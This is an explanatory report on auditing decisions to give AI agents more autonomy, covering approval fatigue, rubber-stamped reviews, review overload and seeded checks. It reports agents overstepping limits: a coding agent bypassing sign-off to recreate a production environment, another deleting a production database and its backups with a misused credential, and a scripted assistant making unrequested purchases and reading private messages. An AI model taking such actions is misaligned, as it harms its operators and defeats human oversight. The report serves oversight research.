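# Auditing why organizations give AI agents more autonomy

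## What counts as giving an agent more autonomy, and what would an audit ask?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, paying a refund or sending a message. Organizations that adopt agents often begin by having a person approve each action, and drop some of those approvals later. Sometimes they do so because the agent's record supports it, and sometimes because approving each action had become tedious, slow or costly. The agent's settings can be the same in both cases. An audit of agent autonomy is an attempt to determine why the organization dropped the approvals, based on what people wrote down when they made the change and what they could have known about the agent and its reviewers.

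The definition of an agent here follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use that company's models. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* adds that a simple chatbot is not an agent, because in an agent the model controls the course of the work. The guide lists refund approval in customer service among the jobs that suit agents, so a refund desk makes a fair example.

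Suppose a retailer has built an agent to handle refund requests. When a customer complains, the agent reads the order history and proposes a refund, which a clerk approves or changes before any money moves. The clerk has approved the last 300 proposals without changing any. A manager now asks to let the agent pay refunds under $200 without a clerk's approval, at a rate of 200 refunds a day.

### Permissions, requests and grants

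A permission is a standing rule about what the agent may do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that permissions name the allowed operation as well as the tool or dataset, such as read-only access to particular rows. By this standard, "May refund the original card, up to $200 per order" is a better permission than "May use the payment system", partly because someone can count errors against it. The refund permission covers an action class, a defined kind of action for which the organization gives permission and counts evidence separately.

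An agent makes an approval request when it stops to ask for permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies these requests among software practitioners, whose agents ask mid-task whether they may run a command, modify a file or reach an outside resource.

The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates an agent's action space, which is everything it can reach, from its autonomy, which is how independently it acts and so how often it pauses for approval. The two can vary separately. An agent with only a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one with access to the whole company may ask before every step. An autonomy grant is therefore any change that lets an agent do more, or do the same with less human approval. An organization that reviews only access lists will miss changes that reduce approval without expanding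 access.

### The forms a grant takes

| Form of grant | At the retailer |
|---|---|
| Wider permission | The agent may now cancel orders as well as refund them |
| Removed approval step | Refunds under $200 go out without the clerk, a setting known as auto-approve |
| Higher limit | The ceiling moves from $200 to $500 |
| Changed default | Agents at newly opened stores start with auto-approve switched on |
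| Stronger model, same permissions | The vendor replaces the model and every setting stays as it was |
| Unrecorded expansion | The clerk keeps clicking "approve" but has stopped reading |

The manager is asking to remove an approval step. This is the easiest way of adding autonomy to audit, because someone has to request it and someone has to change a setting. A change of model is easier to overlook. The new model may combine tools in ways the old one could not, which would let the same permission allow more, and the 300 clean proposals came from a system no longer in use. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists many such changes, including new prompts, tools, memory and subagents. It also points out that authority can become inappropriate even when nothing about the agent has changed. For example, the agent's existing permission becomes riskier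 if the retailer starts selling gift cards, or if fraudsters learn what kind of complaint gets a quick refund.

An unrecorded expansion is a gain in effective autonomy without a documented decision to grant it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 types of failure. They found 44 cases of overextension of delegated authority, in which a grant stays in force after its original conditions have changed, without anyone renewing or narrowing it. Because the incidents come from public repositories of failures, the count can't be used to estimate a rate, but individual cases show how this happens. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services assigned the company's Kiro coding agent to fix a bug. The agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally required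 for production changes. It deleted and recreated an environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for roughly 13 hours. The sign-off rule formally remained in place, and no document recorded a decision to exempt the agent from it.

Access can also be wider from the start than anyone realizes. Wang and colleagues describe a Cursor coding agent at the company PocketOS that found a credential meant for managing internet domains. The credential also allowed changes to production data, and the agent used it to delete the production database and its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. An auditor who asked only who had approved the access would find an approval for domain management, and would also need to ask what that approval had allowed in practice.

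### Levels of autonomy, and ability versus permission

A common way to describe how much autonomy an agent has is to describe what is left for the human. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

- An **operator** plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A **collaborator** shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over at any time.
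- A **consultant** gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and executes.
- An **approver** hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
- An **observer** can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

The retailer's clerk is an approver today. Under the manager's proposal, the clerk would become close to an observer for refunds under $200 and remain an approver for larger ones, so it makes more sense to assign levels to classes of action than to agents. The levels are also coarse, since raising the ceiling from $200 to $500 would put more money at risk without changing the clerk's role for small refunds.

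The levels describe an agent's design, which doesn't always match how people use it. Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping as an open problem at the approver level. A clerk who approves every request without reading it is formally an approver but in practice an observer who doesn't check the logs.

They claim more broadly that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They demonstrate this by describing one imaginary agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn the same idea into a review procedure at ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what a system can do on a five-step scale. That rating sets only a ceiling on the autonomy they may allow. They then weigh the possible impact, whether people can reverse the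 actions, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist, and choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If even the lowest level is too risky, the application goes back for redesign. Zheng, Dong and colleagues compare this to how employees may be fully able to do a task and still need a signature first.

Zheng and colleagues allow that the procedure may also give a less capable agent more freedom than a more capable one if the less capable agent's scope is tight enough, and they treat reversibility as a major factor. Unlike commands to an industrial chemical process, a coding agent's changes to a repository can be rolled back. A wrongly paid refund is somewhere in between, since the retailer can find the error in its books but the customer has the money.

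People can also give an agent less autonomy than it can handle. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by its coding agent, Claude Code, had nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas it would have jumped if capability alone were driving it. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them, and called the difference a "deployment overhang". Anthropic sells the agent, and the length of a work session is only a rough proxy for autonomy. Still, the finding is a reason to take requests like the manager's seriously, because keeping an approval step that no longer catches anything has drawbacks too.

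### Autonomy that follows evidence

Several recent frameworks hold that an agent should earn autonomy by demonstrating reliability rather than receive it by default. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, want progress from one stage of autonomy to the next to rest on demonstrated reliability "rather than assumptions of readiness". *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that applies this principle. Its agents may read anything and may edit files in the user's own directories without asking, but a person approves every job submission. Before letting an agent resubmit a repaired job unattended, the designers would want evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction.

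*Soei* (2026) extends the principle to losing autonomy. It proposes that a coding agent gain a level of autonomy for one class of task when its test scores meet a set requirement, and drop back automatically if later tests or production data cross a threshold, as might happen after a model upgrade.

OpenAI's guide is looser. It advises human oversight of high-risk actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". An organization can easily become more confident in an agent without learning much about its reliability. Three hundred approvals will make most managers confident, but how confident they should be depends on what the clerk was doing during those approvals and on how common an error can be without turning up in 300 tries.

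### The two questions

An auditor who reviews the manager's request a year after someone granted it has to find out whether the evidence was adequate and whether it influenced the decision.

Adequate evidence covers the current version of the agent and the class of action in question, comes from checks that would have caught errors, and is plentiful enough for the harm at stake. The requirement about checks is the most likely to fail. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) distinguishes the quality of an agent's raw output from its quality after a person has corrected it, and argues that authorization must rest on the raw figure because the corrected one also reflects the corrector's diligence. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly argues that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviewed their output before it took effect. An organization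 that removes the reviewer needs to know how the agent performs without one. The retailer's clerk recorded no corrections, so the recorded raw and corrected figures would be identical whether the agent was flawless or the clerk was not reading its output.

To find out whether the evidence affected the decision, an auditor asks whether different evidence would have changed it. If the clerk had corrected 20 of the 300 proposals, would the manager have withdrawn the request, or would somebody have explained the corrections away? The best written record of this is a reversal condition, a finding named in advance that would have led to a different decision. If nobody recorded one, the auditor has to infer the answer from timing, drafts and how the same people handled other requests.

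The two answers combine in four ways:

| | The evidence moved the decision | The evidence did not move the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequate evidence** | Earned grant: the retailer tested the agent and the clerk, and would have refused on a bad result | Sound grant for a poor reason: good test results existed, but the manager wanted the clerk's hours back and never opened them |
| **Inadequate evidence** | Honest mistake: the manager relied on 300 approvals without knowing that the clerk had stopped reading | Unsupported grant: nobody checked, and nobody would have acted on the answer |

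A sound grant made for a poor reason is the awkward case. The permission itself is fine, and revoking it would punish the retailer for being right by luck. But the auditor has found a fault in how the retailer decides. A manager who did not look at good results would not have looked at bad ones either, and will probably decide the next request the same way, perhaps for refunds up to $2,000. Since the results played no part in the decision, nobody is likely to be watching in case they get worse. An honest mistake calls for a different remedy. The manager was willing to follow the evidence, so the remedy is to provide better evidence.

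The same questions apply when an organization refuses to give an agent more autonomy. A retailer that still has a clerk approve every $15 refund, after a year of careful tests has shown the agent can handle them, is also basing its decision on something other than evidence. As a result, it spends more on wages and its customers wait longer.

### Evidence, convenience and fatigue

A decision to give an agent more autonomy is evidence-based if it depended on the agent's record, so that a sufficiently worse record would have led to a refusal. It is convenience-driven if it was made to save time, money or annoyance, and would have been the same over a wide range of records, including no record. It is fatigue-driven if it was made because repeated requests had worn down the reviewers' attention, a condition usually called approval fatigue. Fatigue can also expand an agent's autonomy without any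 decision, as when the clerk stops reading requests before approving them.

Real motives are seldom this distinct. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of the respondents who answered the questions on permissions said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably several times, and about a third said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. A log of approvals would look much the same in both cases. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another, who had three hours to deliver, skipped reading altogether. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, and that designers of permission systems should not treat them as a lasting preference. Volunteers reported their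 own behavior, so the true share of careless approvals may well be higher.

Convenience is a legitimate motive for giving an agent more autonomy. Saving labor is usually why the retailer bought the agent, and at a minute each, 200 approvals take more than three hours of a clerk's day. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions already approve rules instead of approving every action, and proposes doing the same for agents. An agent could act alone when the estimated probability that an action meets all the applicable conditions reaches a threshold, which stays the same or rises as actions become more severe. A large refund would need a higher probability than a small one. Under such a scheme, an organization can write the rule to save labor, but it uses evidence to set the thresholds.

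That division of labor is a reasonable test of mixed motives. Convenience nearly always explains why somebody raised the question, and the manager has no reason to hide it. The request should include both the hours the change would save and an estimate of what unattended errors would cost, so that the decision-maker can compare them. Convenience becomes a problem when the hours saved are used in place of that estimate. Stating the hours also helps people look for other ways to save them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, suggests that organizations consider reducing or eliminating low-value repetitive processes, which may carry less risk than giving them to an agent. If the return policy already determines most small refunds, a fixed rule might pay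 them without an agent or a clerk.

Fatigue is harder to defend than convenience as a reason for giving an agent more autonomy, because it undermines the evidence as well as the motive. A clerk who is tired of approving refunds has a strong reason to welcome auto-approve. The clerk also stops reading the requests and approves them all, which creates a record that seems to justify auto-approve.

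## Why do people give agents more autonomy?

People give agents more autonomy as they get used to them. Records of use are fairly good evidence that this happens, but they don't reliably show why. Researchers have therefore also interviewed users, collected reports of damage and, in one experiment, had a simulated agent overstep its task to see who would stop it.

### What changes with experience

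The largest set of records comes from Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced people also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next stop.

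Anthropic takes the gradual rise in auto-approve as a sign of growing trust, and the interruptions as a sign that people are still watching. New users check every action in advance, which leaves little to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, experienced users still oversee the agent, only in a different way.

But habit could also produce these curves. People who have stopped reading the approval prompts will probably switch them off eventually, and across a large group this would look like a gradual rise. Habit explains the interruptions less well, but they could increase without anyone paying more attention. A user who dislikes an action can refuse it at the approval prompt, but once the prompts are off, the only way to stop it is to interrupt. Not every interruption means the user caught a mistake, either. In a sample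 of 500,000 interruptions, which Anthropic had Claude sort by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

Anthropic offers two more explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. And since everyone starts with approvals switched on, some of the trend may just be people adjusting the product to their preferences. The mix of users also changes as the session count rises. The data cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such unusually heavy users may differ from people who tried the product ten times and left.

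The figures from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence of earned autonomy because they include a measure of performance. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. However, Claude judged both each task's difficulty and whether it had succeeded, and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the interventions are averaged over sessions in general. The figures also can't establish that people intervened less because the agent succeeded more. Still, a retailer would learn more from having both numbers for its refund agent than from 300 approvals.

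The clearest evidence that convenience plays a role comes from data on agents that other companies build with Anthropic's models. Some human involvement was visible in 87% of these agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One explanation Anthropic gives is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People may be supervising agents least where supervision takes the most effort, whether or not the agents have proved reliable.

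Some independent evidence suggests that users stay involved. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they were working with the agent. They pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, usually by sending a correction once the agent had finished. This was true even of people who left all the code writing to the agent. Correcting the agent afterwards works well for code that the developer hasn't released yet, but it would work less well at the refund desk, where the money has already gone out.

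### What users say about their own approvals

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip the agent's displayed reasoning or stop reading it early because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. A third said they had relaxed because an agent had been reliable, and a third said they had just grown careless. These groups may overlap, since respondents could give both answers.

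The interviews show how this can happen. One interviewee paid less attention because the agent had performed reliably, it was running in a controlled environment, its requests had begun to look alike, and there were too many of them to go through. The interviewee said "I stopped caring" when asked about the similar-looking requests. Only the agent's reliability and the controlled environment are good reasons to relax, but all four reasons led to the same approval clicks.

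Most respondents said they pay more attention to riskier requests. About 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Only 48% said they read permission requests carefully in general. If these answers are accurate, people who approve most harmless requests may still take reasonable care over dangerous ones. But the answers are based on what people believe they do, and the sample came from professional contacts and social media, so it may over-represent people with strong feelings about permissions.

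Salerno and colleagues' warning against treating repeated approval as a stable preference applies to permission systems that learn from past approvals how often to ask. *Hedwig* (2026) describes one for coding agents. In its evaluation, a simulated user approved 95% of requests, so the system inferred that the user wanted fewer check-ins and stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans. It still asked when a plan touched security-sensitive files, which limits the damage if the inference is wrong. Real users approve nearly as often, accepting 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Such a system could therefore mistake routine clicking for a preference for more agent autonomy, and expand it without anyone having decided to grant it.

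### Approval fatigue

Salerno and colleagues compare approval fatigue to habituation, the well-studied tendency to notice a security warning less each time it appears. The 93% figure doesn't prove that users are fatigued, because an attentive person would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. A fatigued person would approve the harmful ones too. Detecting this requires other measurements, such as seeded checks, which show the reviewer known errors.

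Reading the prompts may also be less useful than it sounds. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing their access to files, posted between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports include confirmed harm, demonstrated attacks and flaws that had not yet hurt anyone. Human review was a factor in 105 of them, for one or both of two reasons. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed choice. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Users who face hundreds of such prompts in a session have little reason to keep reading them.

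Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative approval prompts drive people to approve everything. Their collection contains only cases in which something went wrong or could have, so it can't establish how much more dangerous auto-approve is than manual approval. In one case, a user of the Cursor coding tool turned off delete protection just so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

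Prompts can also fail when they are few and written in plain language. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and the tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was traveling.

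Yan compared three ways of handling permission. The first group approved or denied every action. For the second, an AI model had sorted the actions in advance into those that could run automatically and those that needed a person's decision, which included all seven overreaching actions. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. All other actions ran automatically, and none of them were overreaching.

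| Permission design | People | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| AI model clears some, refers the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Person writes rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules stopped the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less of it than the people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The gap between the rule writers and the group with the AI model was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

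The reason lies mostly in the rules people wrote. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they had to decide when the agent was about to act, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, people approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. People also approved some actions they had earlier said they would never allow. In 56 cases, participants had answered "never" before the simulated day but their rule was "ask", and they approved the action in 24 of them.

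The number of prompts can't explain this, because the rule writers saw far fewer than the people who approved everything, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. Perhaps the rule writers felt they had already made the important decisions, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that. They didn't feel less protected, and participants in all three groups reported high control over the assistant.

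Some of this overreach may have been welcome. All 31 rule writers who saw the request to call the airport approved it, and a traveler might reasonably have wanted the call. It is harder to see approving the reading of private messages, as 17 of 23 did, as a considered choice. The experiment involved no real money or messages, and Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, although the originally randomized participants showed a similar gap. Even so, the experiment is a warning to anyone who audits permissions by reading settings. A list in which 81% of the rules are "ask" looks cautious, and an approval log shows that a person authorized nearly every action that went too far.

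### Deadlines, targets and too few reviewers

An employee who approves an agent's work usually doesn't decide how much of it arrives, or how fast. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized business-software company where both changed. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the codebase. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

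The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Since the total had tripled, this implies roughly nine times as many changes without human review. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

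Human review also became less thorough. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but approved roughly twice as many without comment afterward. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and approved the extra work without it. Late in the period, the company formalized this practice by sending some changes through AI review and auto-approval.

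Human review became scarcer for all pull requests because there were more of them. Growing confidence in AI-written code doesn't seem to have been the cause. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labeled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than the others, and after the target was set they took about 20% longer to get through review.

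The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. Perhaps much of the lost human review had not been catching anything important. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems, and that the share of changes undone can fall just because the total number of changes grows. They advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer look at. The company's headline metric, the number of merged pull requests, reflected the faster output but not the drop in human review.

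The retailer could end up in the same position if its agent began handling three times as many complaints while one clerk still approved the refunds. The clerk could let the queue grow or spend a third as long on each request. A manager who counts completed refunds would soon notice a growing queue, but might not notice the shorter reviews for a long time.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, describe this pressure from the reviewers' side. They interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, and 2,590 more answered at least part of a survey in July and August 2026. On several questions, respondents compared reviewing now with reviewing before AI-assisted coding:

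| Compared with before | More or agree | Less or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Feeling mentally drained by reviewing | 56% | 24% |
| Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |

Some of the pressure comes from colleagues waiting to merge their changes. One interviewee said, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Some comes from performance targets, such as merging three pull requests a week. Another interviewee complained that leaders assume AI can finish a job in 40 minutes and don't plan time to review it.

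Because of AI, reviewers can also no longer rely on a colleague's record to decide how closely to read a change. They used to read a trusted colleague's code less closely, but now they often can't tell how much of a change the colleague wrote or even read. One interviewee said every change now needs to be reviewed as closely as an intern's work. Many get less scrutiny than that because reviewers don't have time to read every change so carefully.

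About 9% of the people invited took part, and the study covers one company, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The study also gives little evidence that AI review alone will relieve the pressure. Respondents mostly thought AI had made their reviewing better and faster, but those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up. If anything, they reported slightly more, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it.

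Open-source projects show a similar pattern without a corporate target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in public AI research projects. Those with traces of AI authorship were typically less likely to get a formal human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. For the accounts that submitted the most pull requests, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The study selected those accounts by volume, regardless of signs of AI use, so here too the amount of work may matter more than who or what wrote it.

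A few companies have gone further and dropped human review as a matter of policy. Newman and colleagues point to OpenAI and StrongDM, which have built systems where agents develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM's instructions to its agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Supporters of this approach see human review as the bottleneck that keeps companies from getting the productivity they expected from AI. By contrast, the software security organization OWASP and the Debian operating-system project require human review of every pull request, citing security and the need for someone to be responsible.

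StrongDM put its rule in writing, so an auditor can ask what evidence supported it. That is harder to do with the gradual decline that He et al. measured. But calling review a bottleneck shows only that it is slow. The company would also need to show how many errors its reviewers were catching and what will catch those errors now.

### Do agents have too much autonomy or too little?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that a more basic problem than deadlines is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent means following its plan, tools and stated reasoning as they change, usually while trying to get one's own work done. People cope by taking shortcuts. For example, they may assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. They also get less practice at the work itself.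 The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over, yet the hardest cases are left to the operator. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

They also describe how poor oversight could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favor agents that produce confident, simplified summaries, which make the next reviewer less likely to look closely. They present this as a risk and don't claim to have observed it in a deployed agent.

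One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorize partway through a longer plan. Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools help, but say explanations are of little use to someone too tired to read them. So they also want organizations to schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have people regularly do the work without AI.

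Their position paper takes much of its evidence from older kinds of automation, other uses of AI and people's accounts of their own experience. The evidence for tiredness is stronger than the evidence for loss of skill. Newman and colleagues' respondents report being drained, but this may come from having too much to read, and rest or a smaller queue could fix it. A reviewer who has forgotten how to do the work needs practice instead of rest.

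Anthropic makes nearly the opposite complaint, that people give agents less autonomy than they can handle. Besides the growth in long work sessions, it cites an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In practice, only about one turn in a thousand ran longer than 42 minutes. *SWE-chat* reports a similar gap. About one turn in a thousand ran longer than 55 minutes, while METR's estimate for Claude Code was 12 hours.

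These comparisons are weaker than they look. As Anthropic acknowledges, METR measures how long a task would take a person, while the session data measure how long the agent ran, and an agent may finish five hours of human work much faster. METR's tests also have no real-world consequences. A 50% success rate is a poor guide to what an agent should do unattended, since a retailer would not give more autonomy to an agent that got half its refunds wrong. The more persuasive evidence for an overhang is that, among Anthropic's staff, performance on hard tasks rose while interventions fell.

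The two positions are partly compatible. An agent may be able to do more than its permissions allow while its reviewers are getting tired, and both sides conclude that requiring a person to approve every action is a mistake. Anthropic argues that this requirement would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend defining what an agent may do without approval, so that people can focus on decisions that need judgment.

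They disagree about what happens when users no longer approve each action. Anthropic expects experienced users to watch and step in when necessary. Mitchell and colleagues expect them to lose track of what the agent is doing, and so to be least able to help on the rare occasions when they are needed. Rising interruption rates support Anthropic's view only if people are interrupting at the right moments. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare how many serious errors experienced users catch with auto-approve on and how many they catch when approving each action. Yan's experiment counts errors in this way, but with newcomers and a simulated assistant. Participants who had to approve everything stopped 60% of the overreach, so an organization that removes such a step gives up real but incomplete protection.

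## How can records show that a reviewer has stopped checking?

Yan had scripted the overreach, so Yan could count how much of it people missed. The retailer doesn't know which of its 300 refund proposals were wrong, so it can't tell from its log whether the agent made no mistakes or the clerk stopped reading the proposals.

Leaving aside mistaken corrections, the correction rate equals the agent's error rate multiplied by the reviewer's sensitivity, which is the share of errors the reviewer catches. A 1% correction rate could come from an agent that is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer who catches every error, or from an agent that is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer who catches one error in ten.

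This is a problem for any rule that promotes agents on their correction rates. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose one that works skill by skill. An agent moves up when its correction rate is below a set limit and lower than it was three evaluation windows earlier, and a person has authorized the change. If the organization has a validated way of scoring quality automatically, the agent must pass that too. Without such a score, an agent that hadn't improved could meet both numerical conditions if its reviewer checked a little less carefully in each window. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness and recommend monitoring the reviewer's engagement and running periodic seeded checks.

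### Signs in ordinary logs

Some evidence of inattention may already be in the approval log. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. They would also track whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes are higher. All of these signs can have innocent explanations, as can the others an auditor might use:

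| Measure | Possible sign of inattention | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item against its length | Long case histories take the clerk no longer than short ones | The clerk knows which two lines of the history matter |
| Approvals in bursts | Thirty approvals arrive within a minute | The clerk read the whole batch first, then approved it |
| Approval rate by hour and queue length | The rate rises late in the day or when the queue is long | Simpler requests arrive at those times |
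| Details opened | The clerk approves without opening the order history | The summary already shows everything the clerk needs |
| Disagreement between two independent reviewers | A second clerk rejects proposals that the first approved | The return policy is ambiguous |
| Later reversals | Staff reverse many refunds that the clerk approved | New facts emerged, such as an empty return parcel |

The approval rate by hour is especially easy to misread. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) examines nurses who rate the urgency of calls to a Swedish medical advice line. The nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 in the morning, 19.3% at around 6 in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. Tired nurses might give higher ratings to be safe, but the mix of callers also changes during the day,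 partly because other clinics close. It is fairer to compare nurses who take calls in the same hours, some at the end of a shift and others at the start. A retailer with several clerks on staggered shifts could make the same comparison, as long as it assigns requests at random.

Later reversals are likely to undercount the clerk's misses, because a customer who gets too little money will complain but one who gets too much probably won't.

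A second reviewer is more informative, provided they can't see the first reviewer's decisions. Any error the second clerk finds among the 300 approved proposals is one the first clerk missed. If the second clerk finds none, the retailer has learned something about the agent but still doesn't know whether the first clerk would have caught an error. Both clerks may also miss the same error, for example if they rely on the same faulty delivery record.

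### Seeded checks

A seeded check gets around the shortage of known errors by supplying some. At the retailer, it could work like this:

1. Someone outside the clerk's team writes 20 wrong refund proposals, modeled on mistakes the agent has made or plausibly could make, such as a duplicate refund or a return after the deadline. A colleague confirms that each one breaks the return policy and that the clerk's screen contains enough information to tell.
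2. An engineer tags the proposals in the payment system so that approving them moves no money, and attaches them to dummy accounts in case the tag fails. The clerk can't see the tags.
3. The system adds the proposals to the clerk's queue at random times over ten working days, about two a day among 200 real ones.
4. The retailer counts a catch when the clerk rejects a seeded proposal or corrects the planted error, and a miss when the clerk approves it. It also counts how many correct proposals the clerk rejects, because a clerk who rejected everything would catch every error.

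Suppose the clerk catches 6 of the 20. The estimated sensitivity is 30%, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 12% to 54%. If the true sensitivity were 12%, the clerk would catch six or more only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 54%, six or fewer about 2.5% of the time. So the retailer can be fairly sure that the clerk catches fewer than three-quarters of such errors, but can't tell whether the clerk catches one in eight or one in two.

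More seeds would narrow the interval. If the clerk caught 60 of 200, it would run from roughly 24% to 37%, but planting 200 seeds at two a day would take 100 working days, and the clerk's habits could change in that time. With only 20 seeds, even catching all of them would leave a lower limit of about 83%.

A score of 30% weakens the manager's case for auto-approve, because 300 uncorrected proposals are then poor evidence that the agent is reliable. It also weakens the case for leaving the approval step as it is, since about seven in ten errors of these kinds would get through. The retailer would need to recheck real proposals carefully to find out how many errors they contain.

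### What airports learned

Airports run seeded checks on a large scale through a system called threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security officer spots it. Under European Union rules, officers at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

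Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, examined the system at one European airport, where officers found 88% of the projected threats. They asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images, deliberately including extra ones that had been missed. After adjusting for this, they found that 34% looked unrealistic. Some had visible flaws, such as a threat that seemed to pass through another object, and others showed a threat where nobody would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Of the images with loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

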